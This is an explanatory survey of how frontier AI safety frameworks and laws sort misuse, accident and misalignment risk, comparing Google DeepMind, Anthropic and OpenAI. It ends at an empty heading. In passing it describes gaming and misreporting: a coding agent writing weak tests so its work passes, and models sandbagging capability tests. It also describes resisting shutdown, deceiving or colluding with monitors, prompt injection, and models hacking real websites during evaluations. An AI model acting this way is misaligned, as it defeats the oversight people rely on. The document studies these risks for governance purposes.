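# How frontier AI frameworks and laws sort misuse, accident and misalignment risk

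## What are misuse, accident and misalignment?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They write software, answer expert questions in biology and chemistry, and work as agents that carry out computer tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could contribute to very severe harm, such as a biological attack, a cyberattack on essential services, or an AI system that nobody can shut down. Developers and governments have written rules on which risks developers must assess and what they must do about them. These rules sort the risks into categories, which differ from one document to the next.

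Much of the research literature divides misuse, accident and misalignment by cause. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. An accident is harm that results from error, malfunction or unreliability and that neither a person nor the model aimed to cause. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims or tendencies that its developer and user did not intend. The phrase "loss of control" often appears beside these three, but it refers to an outcome in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Misalignment may lead to this outcome. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) also considers the possibility that a person deliberately builds or instructs a system to escape control.

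The documents that contain the rules differ in how binding they are. A safety framework is a developer's own published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It binds only that developer, which can rewrite it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a document, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies that sign its *Safety & Security Chapter* use it to meet the EU AI Act's legal duties for the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have those duties. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that do not sign must show compliance in some other way, and the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on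 August 2, 2026. California's SB 53 is a statute that requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

### A grid of causes

Two questions separate the causes. Does a person intend harm? And does the model behave as its developer intended?

| | Model behaves as intended | Model does not behave as intended |
|---|---|---|
| A person intends harm | Misuse: a fraudster clones a voice with an AI tool and poses as the victim's relative to get money | No settled name: an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows them against its user's wishes |
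| No person intends harm | Accident: an agent running a power grid has no record that a line needs maintenance, and overloads it | Misalignment: a coding agent has learned to get its work approved instead of writing good code, and writes weak tests that let faults through |

The second question is about the model's conduct, not the result. The agent that burns out the power line is doing the job its developer built it for but fails because it lacks a fact. The coding agent has all the facts it needs but is working towards the wrong goal. Both examples come from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from very capable AI.

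Accident and misalignment can look identical from outside. A false answer is a mistake if the model had nothing better to go on, but misalignment if the model "knew" the right answer. Shah and colleagues define this kind of knowing broadly. They call a model misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and which must therefore lie in the system or its training. The model need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings that the model was never told about. In their example, a model tells a normally funny joke to a user who is at a funeral.

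This makes misalignment a wide category. A loan-scoring system with a bias against minority applicants counts as misaligned, because some part of the model responds to the applicant's protected status, although many people would call the system faulty. The category is also hard to apply after an incident, because it depends on what was inside the model at the time, which logs of the model's actions don't record.

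The top right cell, where a person means harm and the model also departs from its developer's intentions, has no agreed name, and authors treat it differently. The attack in the table is a prompt injection, which the *International AI Safety Report* discusses in a box in its section on reliability failures, under malfunctions, even though a malicious person sets it off. The report also refers readers to its section on cyberattacks. Shah and colleagues consider a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) out of the company. They call this a combination of misuse and misalignment and recommend the safeguards for both, leaving open whether combinations need safeguards of their own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes cascades in which misuse enables misalignment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)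 uses separate variables for the degree of autonomous misalignment and the severity of human misuse. The notation allows both to be high at once but has no term for that case.

The border between this cell and ordinary misuse is also unclear. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a user who tricks a model into complying, known as a jailbreak, has made it behave in a way the developer did not intend. A strict reading of the grid would put every jailbreak in the unnamed cell. Shah and colleagues treat jailbreaks as misuse, which seems sensible because the user is the one who wants the harm.

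### Where the scheme came from

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), people already commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Accident risk then meant harm from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways", which covers much of what researchers now call misalignment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the division was useful but too narrow. It draws attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed, and therefore to remedies that change one person's motives or make one engineer more careful. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it and how those incentives shape the technology. They argued that in some situations the danger would stay about the same even if any one actor behaved better.

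Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake. Commentators at first blamed the vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. The crash counts as an accident under the grid because nobody intended harm. That classification is correct, but it leaves out the most important decision, which was to switch off the brake.

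People disagree about whether "accident" is the right word for this kind of carelessness. A commenter on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took its author to think that negligent but unintended catastrophes fall between the two categories and may make up most of the risk. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

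The Google DeepMind paper, which Dafoe co-wrote, keeps misuse and structural risks but splits the old accident category into misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it causes harm without knowing. Shah and colleagues chose these areas because each calls for different safeguards. A developer tries to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. To address misalignment, it tries to train the model well and, in case that fails, treats the model like an employee who might be working against the company. Shah and colleagues warn that the areas overlap, leave gaps and are "not a categorization".

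They then set two of the four areas aside. They think structural risks often need new norms or institutions that no single developer can supply. They consider mistakes much less likely to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering already prevents most catastrophes from human error and should work on AI errors too. The two exceptions they name are research that produces a dangerous technology without anyone realising it and military uses under competitive pressure. They acknowledge that the argument depends on people continuing to apply the precautions, which the Uber engineers failed to do when they turned off one that worked.

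The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, so accident and misalignment again share a heading. Systemic risks, such as job losses or a decline in people's critical thinking, come from the widespread use of AI. The EU AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. An AI-assisted cyberattack can therefore be a systemic risk under the EU's rules and malicious use in the international report. The *International AI Safety Report*, like Shah and colleagues, says that its categories overlap and are incomplete.

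Other authors divide these risks differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys several of their schemes. One has misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance. Another has malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. A third puts accidents and misuse in one pathway and misaligned AI in another. Most of the schemes include deliberate misuse, but there is much less agreement about how to divide unintended harms.

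### Sorting by cause, by harm or by capability

A rule can sort risks by cause, by harm domain (the type of harm, whatever its cause) or by capability (what a model can do). Suppose a criminal group uses a model to find weaknesses in an electricity company's software and to write the code for an attack that blacks out a city.

This case is misuse when sorted by cause. Shah and colleagues illustrate misuse with almost the same case, in which a hacker attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help. The label depends entirely on the group's intent. If an agent managing the grid had caused the same blackout by overloading a line it believed to be sound, the event would be an accident, and if the agent had done it knowingly, against its developer's wishes, it would be misalignment. An investigator has to establish who or what wanted the outcome before classifying the case, and that may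 be the hardest thing to establish early on.

When risks are sorted by harm domain, the attack counts as cyber offence, one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU chapter must assess. This classification doesn't require knowing the attacker's motive, or even whether the attacker was human. The overloaded line blacks out the same city, but it doesn't count as cyber offence because it involves no attack.

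Sorting by capability happens before any attack. A developer tests whether its model could help someone carry out such an attack, and compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. The label applies to the model. If the blackout happens, it is evidence that the model was more capable or less well guarded than the developer believed. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the three dangers that developers' frameworks most often cover are cyberattacks, help in making biological weapons, and the automation of AI research.

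Few schemes sort risks on a single basis. Of those three common dangers, biological weapons are a type of harm, while automated AI research is an ability that could lead to many types of harm. Some frameworks add deceptive alignment, a cause of harm in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developer's.

### Capability and propensity

A threshold based on capability leaves out what a model tends to do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) define a model's capabilities as the tasks it would usually succeed at if it tried, and its propensities as its behavioural tendencies. A model may be able to teach someone to make a biological weapon but refrain from doing so, in which case it has the capability without the propensity.

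In misuse, the person supplies the intention, so the model mainly contributes a dangerous capability, and its tendency to refuse works as a safeguard. Misalignment requires both a dangerous capability and a harmful tendency in the model. The *International AI Safety Report* says that loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do so.

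Some evidence suggests that propensity does not simply follow from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models try to use harmful tools under pressure, found that general capability was "largely decoupled" from safety propensity and that more capable models were not inherently safer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared systems with similar capabilities and found that differences in their propensities led to predictable differences in task performance. The traits it measured were mostly mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so the result supports the general distinction between capability and propensity more than any claim about dangerous tendencies.

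Propensities are also hard to measure. Many tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are weak evidence of how an agent built on the same model would behave, because the agent would face a long stream of emails, files and messages and could act on them directly. They accept that their evidence is preliminary. Capability tests have a related weakness, since in some experiments models scored lower than usual when told that a high score would restrict their deployment.

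The legal texts still rely mainly on capability. SB 53 requires developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the EU chapter, signatories define risk tiers by capability and may add propensities. Capability thresholds work best for misuse and worst for accidents. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of ability or information, and the first remedy they propose is to make systems more capable. But they also expect each mistake to do more damage as agents take on more work in the real world, so a model below every threshold could still cause an accident such as overloading the power line.

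## How do Google DeepMind and Anthropic sort risks?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both build their safety frameworks on capability thresholds and group those thresholds partly by cause. Google DeepMind has one group for misuse and another for misalignment and automated AI research. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned models and one for automated research. Neither company has a threshold for accidents.

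### Google DeepMind's two groups

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) defines its two groups in footnotes. Misuse means the risk of "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated models to cause harm". An exfiltrated model is one whose weights have left the company without permission, so the definition covers people who steal a model as well as customers who misuse one.

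The other group is called "machine learning R&D and misalignment", and its footnote describes two sets of scenarios. In one, a misaligned model itself creates a risk of significant or severe harm. In the other, a model's skill at AI research makes misalignment, misuse or structural risks worse. The group therefore covers more than one cause. For example, if a hostile organisation used a stolen model to build a more dangerous one, the case would belong both here and under misuse.

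Most of the thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind sets each one by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe.

| Group | Level | What the model can do | Recommended security for the weights |
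|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | CBRN, tracked | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | No set level |
| Misuse | CBRN uplift 1 | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Misuse | Cyber uplift 1 | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Misuse | Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same scale of harm | 2+ |
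| ML R&D and misalignment | Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Understand its surroundings and get around basic oversight, so that the company cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | No set level |
| ML R&D and misalignment | ML R&D acceleration 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates (judged by actual use) | 3 |
| ML R&D and misalignment | ML R&D automation 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

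The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, except for level 2+, which Google DeepMind added to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The recommended levels differ largely because the expected attackers differ. The people whom a model would help most with a biological weapon have few resources, and Google DeepMind doubts that they could carry out a sophisticated theft. A model that automates AI research would let a thief with enough computing power develop far more dangerous models, so Google DeepMind recommends much stronger security for it, provided that the whole industry does the same.

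In Google DeepMind's scheme, misalignment has a tracked level but no critical level of its own. It reaches a severe scale only once a model is also very good at AI research. A model that could hide from its overseers but was a mediocre researcher would reach only the tracked level. The threshold for that level is also based on ability. Once a model crosses it, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the model and may consider its propensities. The company can accept the risk if the model is very unlikely to have harmful propensities.

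Google DeepMind groups manipulation with misuse, describing the domain as the risk that manipulative models are "misused" and attaching the safeguards for misuse. Manipulation fits this group less obviously than the other domains do, because the definition of the level describes what a model can do to the people who talk to it and does not mention a malicious person. A misaligned model might use the same ability to talk an employee out of shutting it down.

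### Different safeguards for each group

For misuse, Google DeepMind's possible safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring use, moderating accounts, verifying users, finding and patching jailbreaks, and paying outsiders to report weaknesses. For misalignment and automated research, it lists limits on what the model can reach, monitoring with escalation to people, audits, alignment training, and measures against large-scale misuse. The lists cite the matching sections of Shah and colleagues' paper, so the framework keeps that paper's distinction between guarding against a bad user and guarding against the model.

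The grouping also determines when the company must act. For misuse, it must show that its deployment safeguards are adequate before an external release. This doesn't apply to internal use, where it considers ordinary controls such as background checks and access restrictions sufficient against employees who might misuse a model. For misalignment and automated research, the requirement also covers "high-risk internal deployments", such as letting a model build the company's security infrastructure or automate its AI research. A model could sabotage its developer's work even if it is never released.

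Google DeepMind also considers different evidence for misuse and misalignment. In judging misuse, it may consider whether a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, in which case another release adds little risk because criminals can use the rival's model. The deployment factors it lists for misalignment leave this out and include the model's propensities instead. The omission makes sense because a misaligned model working inside Google is a danger to Google whatever its competitors sell.

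Protecting the weights helps against both groups of risks, since it can stop a thief from stealing them and a model from copying itself out. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the RAND scale was not specifically designed for the risks from automated research, but uses it because it is the most useful reference available.

### How the grouping changed

The first version, from May 2024, listed risk domains without grouping them by cause. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents, gives the domains as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D. The last three are fields of activity or research, while autonomy is a property of a model that could matter whether or not a person means harm. The second version, from February 2025, does divide risks by cause. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework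 Version 2.0* summarises it as covering misuse and deceptive alignment.

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added a level for harmful manipulation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025), the level covered advanced models that could alter people's beliefs and behaviour at scale. The same version extended safety reviews to models that might resist shutdown. Google DeepMind presented manipulation as misuse from the start. Its announcement, quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, describes abilities that "could be misused" to change beliefs. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind still calls the level exploratory and the research behind it nascent.

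In April 2026 Google DeepMind merged misalignment, previously a separate exploratory domain, with machine learning R&D. The changelog gives no reason, but the framework's text implies one by treating the levels of the combined domain as successive steps. Misalignment risks may begin at the stealth level, and misalignment, misuse and structural risks may become severe at the research levels. With the merger, the company also introduced a formal process for deciding whether the risk at the stealth level is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, considers it an improvement overall but objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

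### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's policy used to define capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4 of July 8, has a table of four thresholds, with the company's own plans for each and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because it thinks the world could be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued.

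Those recommendations are mainly arguments that a developer should be able to make. Each argument is about particular people or systems, so readers can see which causes Anthropic has in mind.

**Non-novel chemical and biological weapons.** A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The developer should argue that neither its products nor stolen model weights will make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause such harm. Anthropic's own plan relies on classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. It also includes controls on who is exempt from the classifiers, searches for jailbreaks, and protection of the weights.

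**Novel chemical and biological weapons.** Here Anthropic imagines a better-equipped team of attackers, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes but no world-class specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. A model meets the threshold if it could stand in for that specialist in developing a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The developer should argue that even such a team would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic plans to apply its existing protections to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting these threats early.

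Both of these thresholds concern misuse.

**Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings.** For this threshold, the developer should argue that its AI systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threshold depends on how a model is used as well as on its abilities, and applies to systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to act independently and deceptively. Anthropic expects the first such systems to be inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. While the danger is only plausible, the argument may rest on what the model cannot do. Later, the argument will probably need monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence about the model's propensities.

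A person can still cause this risk. The definition covers systems that could commit sabotage if directed towards it "either deliberately or inadvertently", which could include a model that someone secretly trained to act against its developer. That case belongs in the grid's unnamed cell, but Anthropic groups it with misalignment.

**Automated R&D in key domains.** The last threshold covers models that could replace large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly helps to double the rate of AI progress and the trend points to still faster progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year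 multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

At this point the developer should make three arguments, one for each possible source of harm:

- No outside user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Malicious insiders with the highest access will not gain significant help either. Anthropic says controls must restrict everyone up to the chief executive.
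- The models do not have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own.

The insider argument differs sharply from Google DeepMind's position on misuse, where the company treats background checks and access restrictions as enough. This is partly because of the capabilities considered, since Google DeepMind makes that judgement only about CBRN, cyber and manipulation.

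### Cyber offence is not in the table

None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks. The table also does not name radiological or nuclear weapons, although "weapons development" is one of the fields in which automated research would count. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It addresses SB 53's lower statutory threshold in a separate compliance framework.

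Anthropic does act against criminals who use its models for hacking, but under other policies. In a threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described disrupting malicious use in seven areas, including cyber operations, between December 2025 and August 2026. Suppose again that a criminal group uses a model to black out a city. Google DeepMind would refer to its cyber level and the safeguards that come with it. Anthropic's table would have no threshold that covers the attack unless the model had also reached the threshold for automated research, where the arguments cover any catastrophic harm by users.

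The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd. He accepts that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own to qualify, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice. His point is stronger when the model itself is the attacker. A misaligned model could use hacking to carry out the sabotage that Anthropic does assess, so the company already has to study that ability.

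### The February 2026 risk report

Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The first, the February *Risk Report* (2026), covered all of Anthropic's models but focused on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It had a separate section for each threshold, and each section used different evidence.

| Threat | Main finding about the model | Current safeguards | Rating |
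|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by the model | No dangerous coherent goals; not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence | Internal monitoring, security controls, alignment audits | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated R&D | Good at long software tasks, but far from automating research | Monitoring of R&D abilities, checks for dangerous goals | Very low |
| Non-novel weapons | High levels of biology and chemistry knowledge | Classifiers, jailbreak searches, vetting of exempt users, weight security | Very low but not negligible |
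| Novel weapons | Not yet able to help well-resourced groups make novel weapons | Monitoring of capabilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic used different kinds of reasoning to reach ratings that look comparable. For non-novel weapons, it accepted that the model had a lot of relevant knowledge and relied on safeguards that outsiders could attack and test. For novel weapons, it relied on the model's limited capabilities. For sabotage, it needed evidence about the model's goals, which it drew from experience with earlier models, alignment tests, early attempts to interpret the model's internal activity, and exercises with models deliberately given bad tendencies. It also had to argue that the model could not have manipulated those tests. A model might deliberately underperform on a biology exam too, but the problem is more serious in alignment testing because the possible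 deception is itself under investigation.

Anthropic's February definition of sabotage included some accidents. A model might inadvertently alter the results of safety research, and Anthropic listed "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the possible reasons for harm. This put accidents and misalignment in the same category, as the *International AI Safety Report* does under "malfunctions". Code review can catch both kinds of failure, but an audit for dangerous goals would not flag a model without such goals that is about to make an error.

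In April, between the two reports, Anthropic separately assessed Claude Mythos Preview. It found that the model appeared to be its best-aligned release so far, but was also much more capable and used with more autonomy. The model still sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. Its level of risk therefore depended on more than its propensity to misbehave.

### The August 2026 risk report

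Anthropic's second report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and renamed the sabotage threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings". It also narrowed the subject and, as thezvi describes it, excludes sloppy code and "honest mistakes". A computation inside a model counts as misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the document in which Anthropic sets out the model's intended character.

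Like Shah and colleagues' "intrinsic reasons", this definition depends on something inside the model rather than on the result. It separates misalignment from accident more clearly than the February wording did, but it leaves accidents out. thezvi relays an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that a model could carelessly train another model or start a group of subordinate agents, and so produce a misaligned system without having been misaligned itself. The assessment would not cover that carelessness, even though it could cover the resulting system.

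The August report breaks the risk into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up across a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each part, the calculation has the form

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

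Anthropic applies the formula using a chain of claims rather than precise numbers. It argues that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that training or testing would probably have revealed severe, widespread misalignment, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from narrower kinds. Even if widespread misalignment had gone unnoticed, the report calls it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would limit the damage. thezvi disagrees with this last claim, arguing that misalignment which had escaped every test would probably escape the safeguards too. If both the tests and the safeguards depend on noticing bad behaviour, the second and third barriers cannot lower the estimated risk much once the first has failed.

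He also points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three cases where they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. This is direct evidence against relying heavily on monitoring, but it does not show that the models had the persistent hidden goals that worry Anthropic most.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Cyber harm can therefore change a rating in Anthropic's scheme even though it has no threshold of its own. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the risk from non-novel weapons also rose after Anthropic disclosed a lapse in its safeguards.

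Automated research was also rated "low". According to a news report carried by Webull, AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster but, in the company's view, not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, or stop registering improvements. The February table rated this risk "very low", although ai.rud.is describes the rating as unchanged.

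Outside reviewers have examined parts of this evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had no objection to how the February report presented its evidence, but objected that the argument missed the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. This is a serious gap for a threat model concerned with speed, since a company could move much faster while people still did some of the work. For the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

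### Where automated AI research belongs

Anthropic and Google DeepMind swapped positions in early 2026 on whether to group misalignment with automated AI research. Anthropic used to attach misalignment to its threshold for AI research. According to its May 2025 changelog, the main danger at that threshold was a model sabotaging the company from within, and a model that crossed it required a case showing how Anthropic had dealt with misalignment. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, so it wrote sabotage reports for its strongest models without waiting for a clear answer (Anthropic, 2026). Its rewritten policy then gave misalignment and automated research separate rows, and Google DeepMind combined them two months later.

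Automated research can lead to harm in at least three ways. A state might steal a model and use it to develop better weapons, which is misuse. A misaligned model might do the research itself and pass its aims on to its successors. Or a company might use a model lawfully and advance so quickly that governments and rivals cannot adapt. This can happen even when nobody intends harm and the model does what its developer wants.

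Google DeepMind recognises all three when it calls this ability a "cross-cutting risk factor" for misalignment, misuse and structural risks. Its safeguards address the first two by limiting and monitoring the model, trying to prevent large-scale misuse, and protecting the weights. Placing the ability in the same domain as misalignment usefully brings high-risk internal use under review. But the label misleads readers who expect everything in the group to involve a model with the wrong aims.

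Anthropic keeps the ability separate and asks for the three arguments about users, insiders and the model. This makes it clearer who might cause harm, but repeats much of what the other rows require, at a higher standard. The arguments fit lawful acceleration poorly, because a company that upset the balance of power with its leaders' approval would not have a malicious insider in the usual sense, and its model might be aligned.

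One other part of Anthropic's policy bears on that case. If the company has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise would therefore restrain a company far ahead of its competitors, but not several companies accelerating together.

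## How do OpenAI and other large developers sort risks?

OpenAI sorts risks by what a model can do, and considers their causes when it chooses safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in version 2, sets out the company's own scheme for deciding when a model needs more protection before release or further development. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the EU, and sorts risks mostly by type of harm.

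### Tracked and research categories

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI keeps two lists of capabilities that could lead to such harm. It tests each major release for those on the first list, the Tracked Categories, and prepares safeguards in advance. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable.

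To enter this list, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** At least one plausible scenario reaches the level of severe harm.
- **Net new.** Nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of 2021.
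- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or have no workable way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

None of these criteria depends on who or what causes the harm, so an accident could qualify in principle. But the second criterion makes that unlikely, because capability tests don't predict accidents well.

The second list, the Research Categories, covers capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. Some need more study before OpenAI can measure them rigorously. Others could weaken the safeguards for the Tracked Categories, though they would not cause harm directly.

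- **Long-range autonomy:** carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.
- **Sandbagging:** performing differently in a safety test than in real use.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and gathering resources.
- **Undermining safeguards:** for example, deceiving overseers, colluding with the models that monitor it, or planting weaknesses in safety code.
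- **Nuclear and radiological:** helping someone create a radiological threat, or develop or obtain a nuclear one.

Apart from nuclear and radiological capabilities, this list describes much of what a misaligned model would need to escape control. OpenAI defines two items on the list, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, as an "ability and propensity", but it defines all three Tracked Categories by ability alone.

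The Research Categories do lead to some requirements. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any Tracked Category. If a model sandbags, OpenAI must find a way of testing that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. But the Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds of their own, so a model that was skilled at deception but weak in biology, hacking and AI research would not trigger the main requirements.

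OpenAI reached this arrangement by splitting an older category called "model autonomy". It moved self-improvement to the tracked list because it saw a distinct danger that AI capabilities could accelerate in ways that are hard to follow. Long-range autonomy and replication became research topics because their threat models were not mature enough. Nuclear and radiological capabilities also moved to the research list, since nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

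OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it does not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lie with society as a whole. The company still acts against influence operations through its usage policies and investigations. Five months later, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

### High and Critical thresholds

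Each Tracked Category has two thresholds. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. At High, OpenAI must have suitable security while developing the model and adequate safeguards before deploying it. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

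| Tracked Category | High | Critical | Required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the making of a biological threat without people | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal | Security controls; misuse safeguards for external release; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use |
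| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research | Security controls |

OpenAI would rate self-improvement capability as Critical if either of two signs appeared. The early sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is that a full generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is based on a doubling of the rate of progress. The baselines differ, but a company could plausibly pass Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's late sign appeared.

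OpenAI first runs automated tests, and can then order slower checks by experts or outside organisations. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. In its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, for example, OpenAI treats all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below High in self-improvement.

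OpenAI designs its capability tests around misuse. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools, and tries to draw out as much ability as an attacker could. This method assumes that the model is trying to succeed. A misaligned model might have reasons to underperform deliberately (sandbagging), which matters a great deal because OpenAI's scheme relies on measured ability.

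### Safeguards sorted by cause

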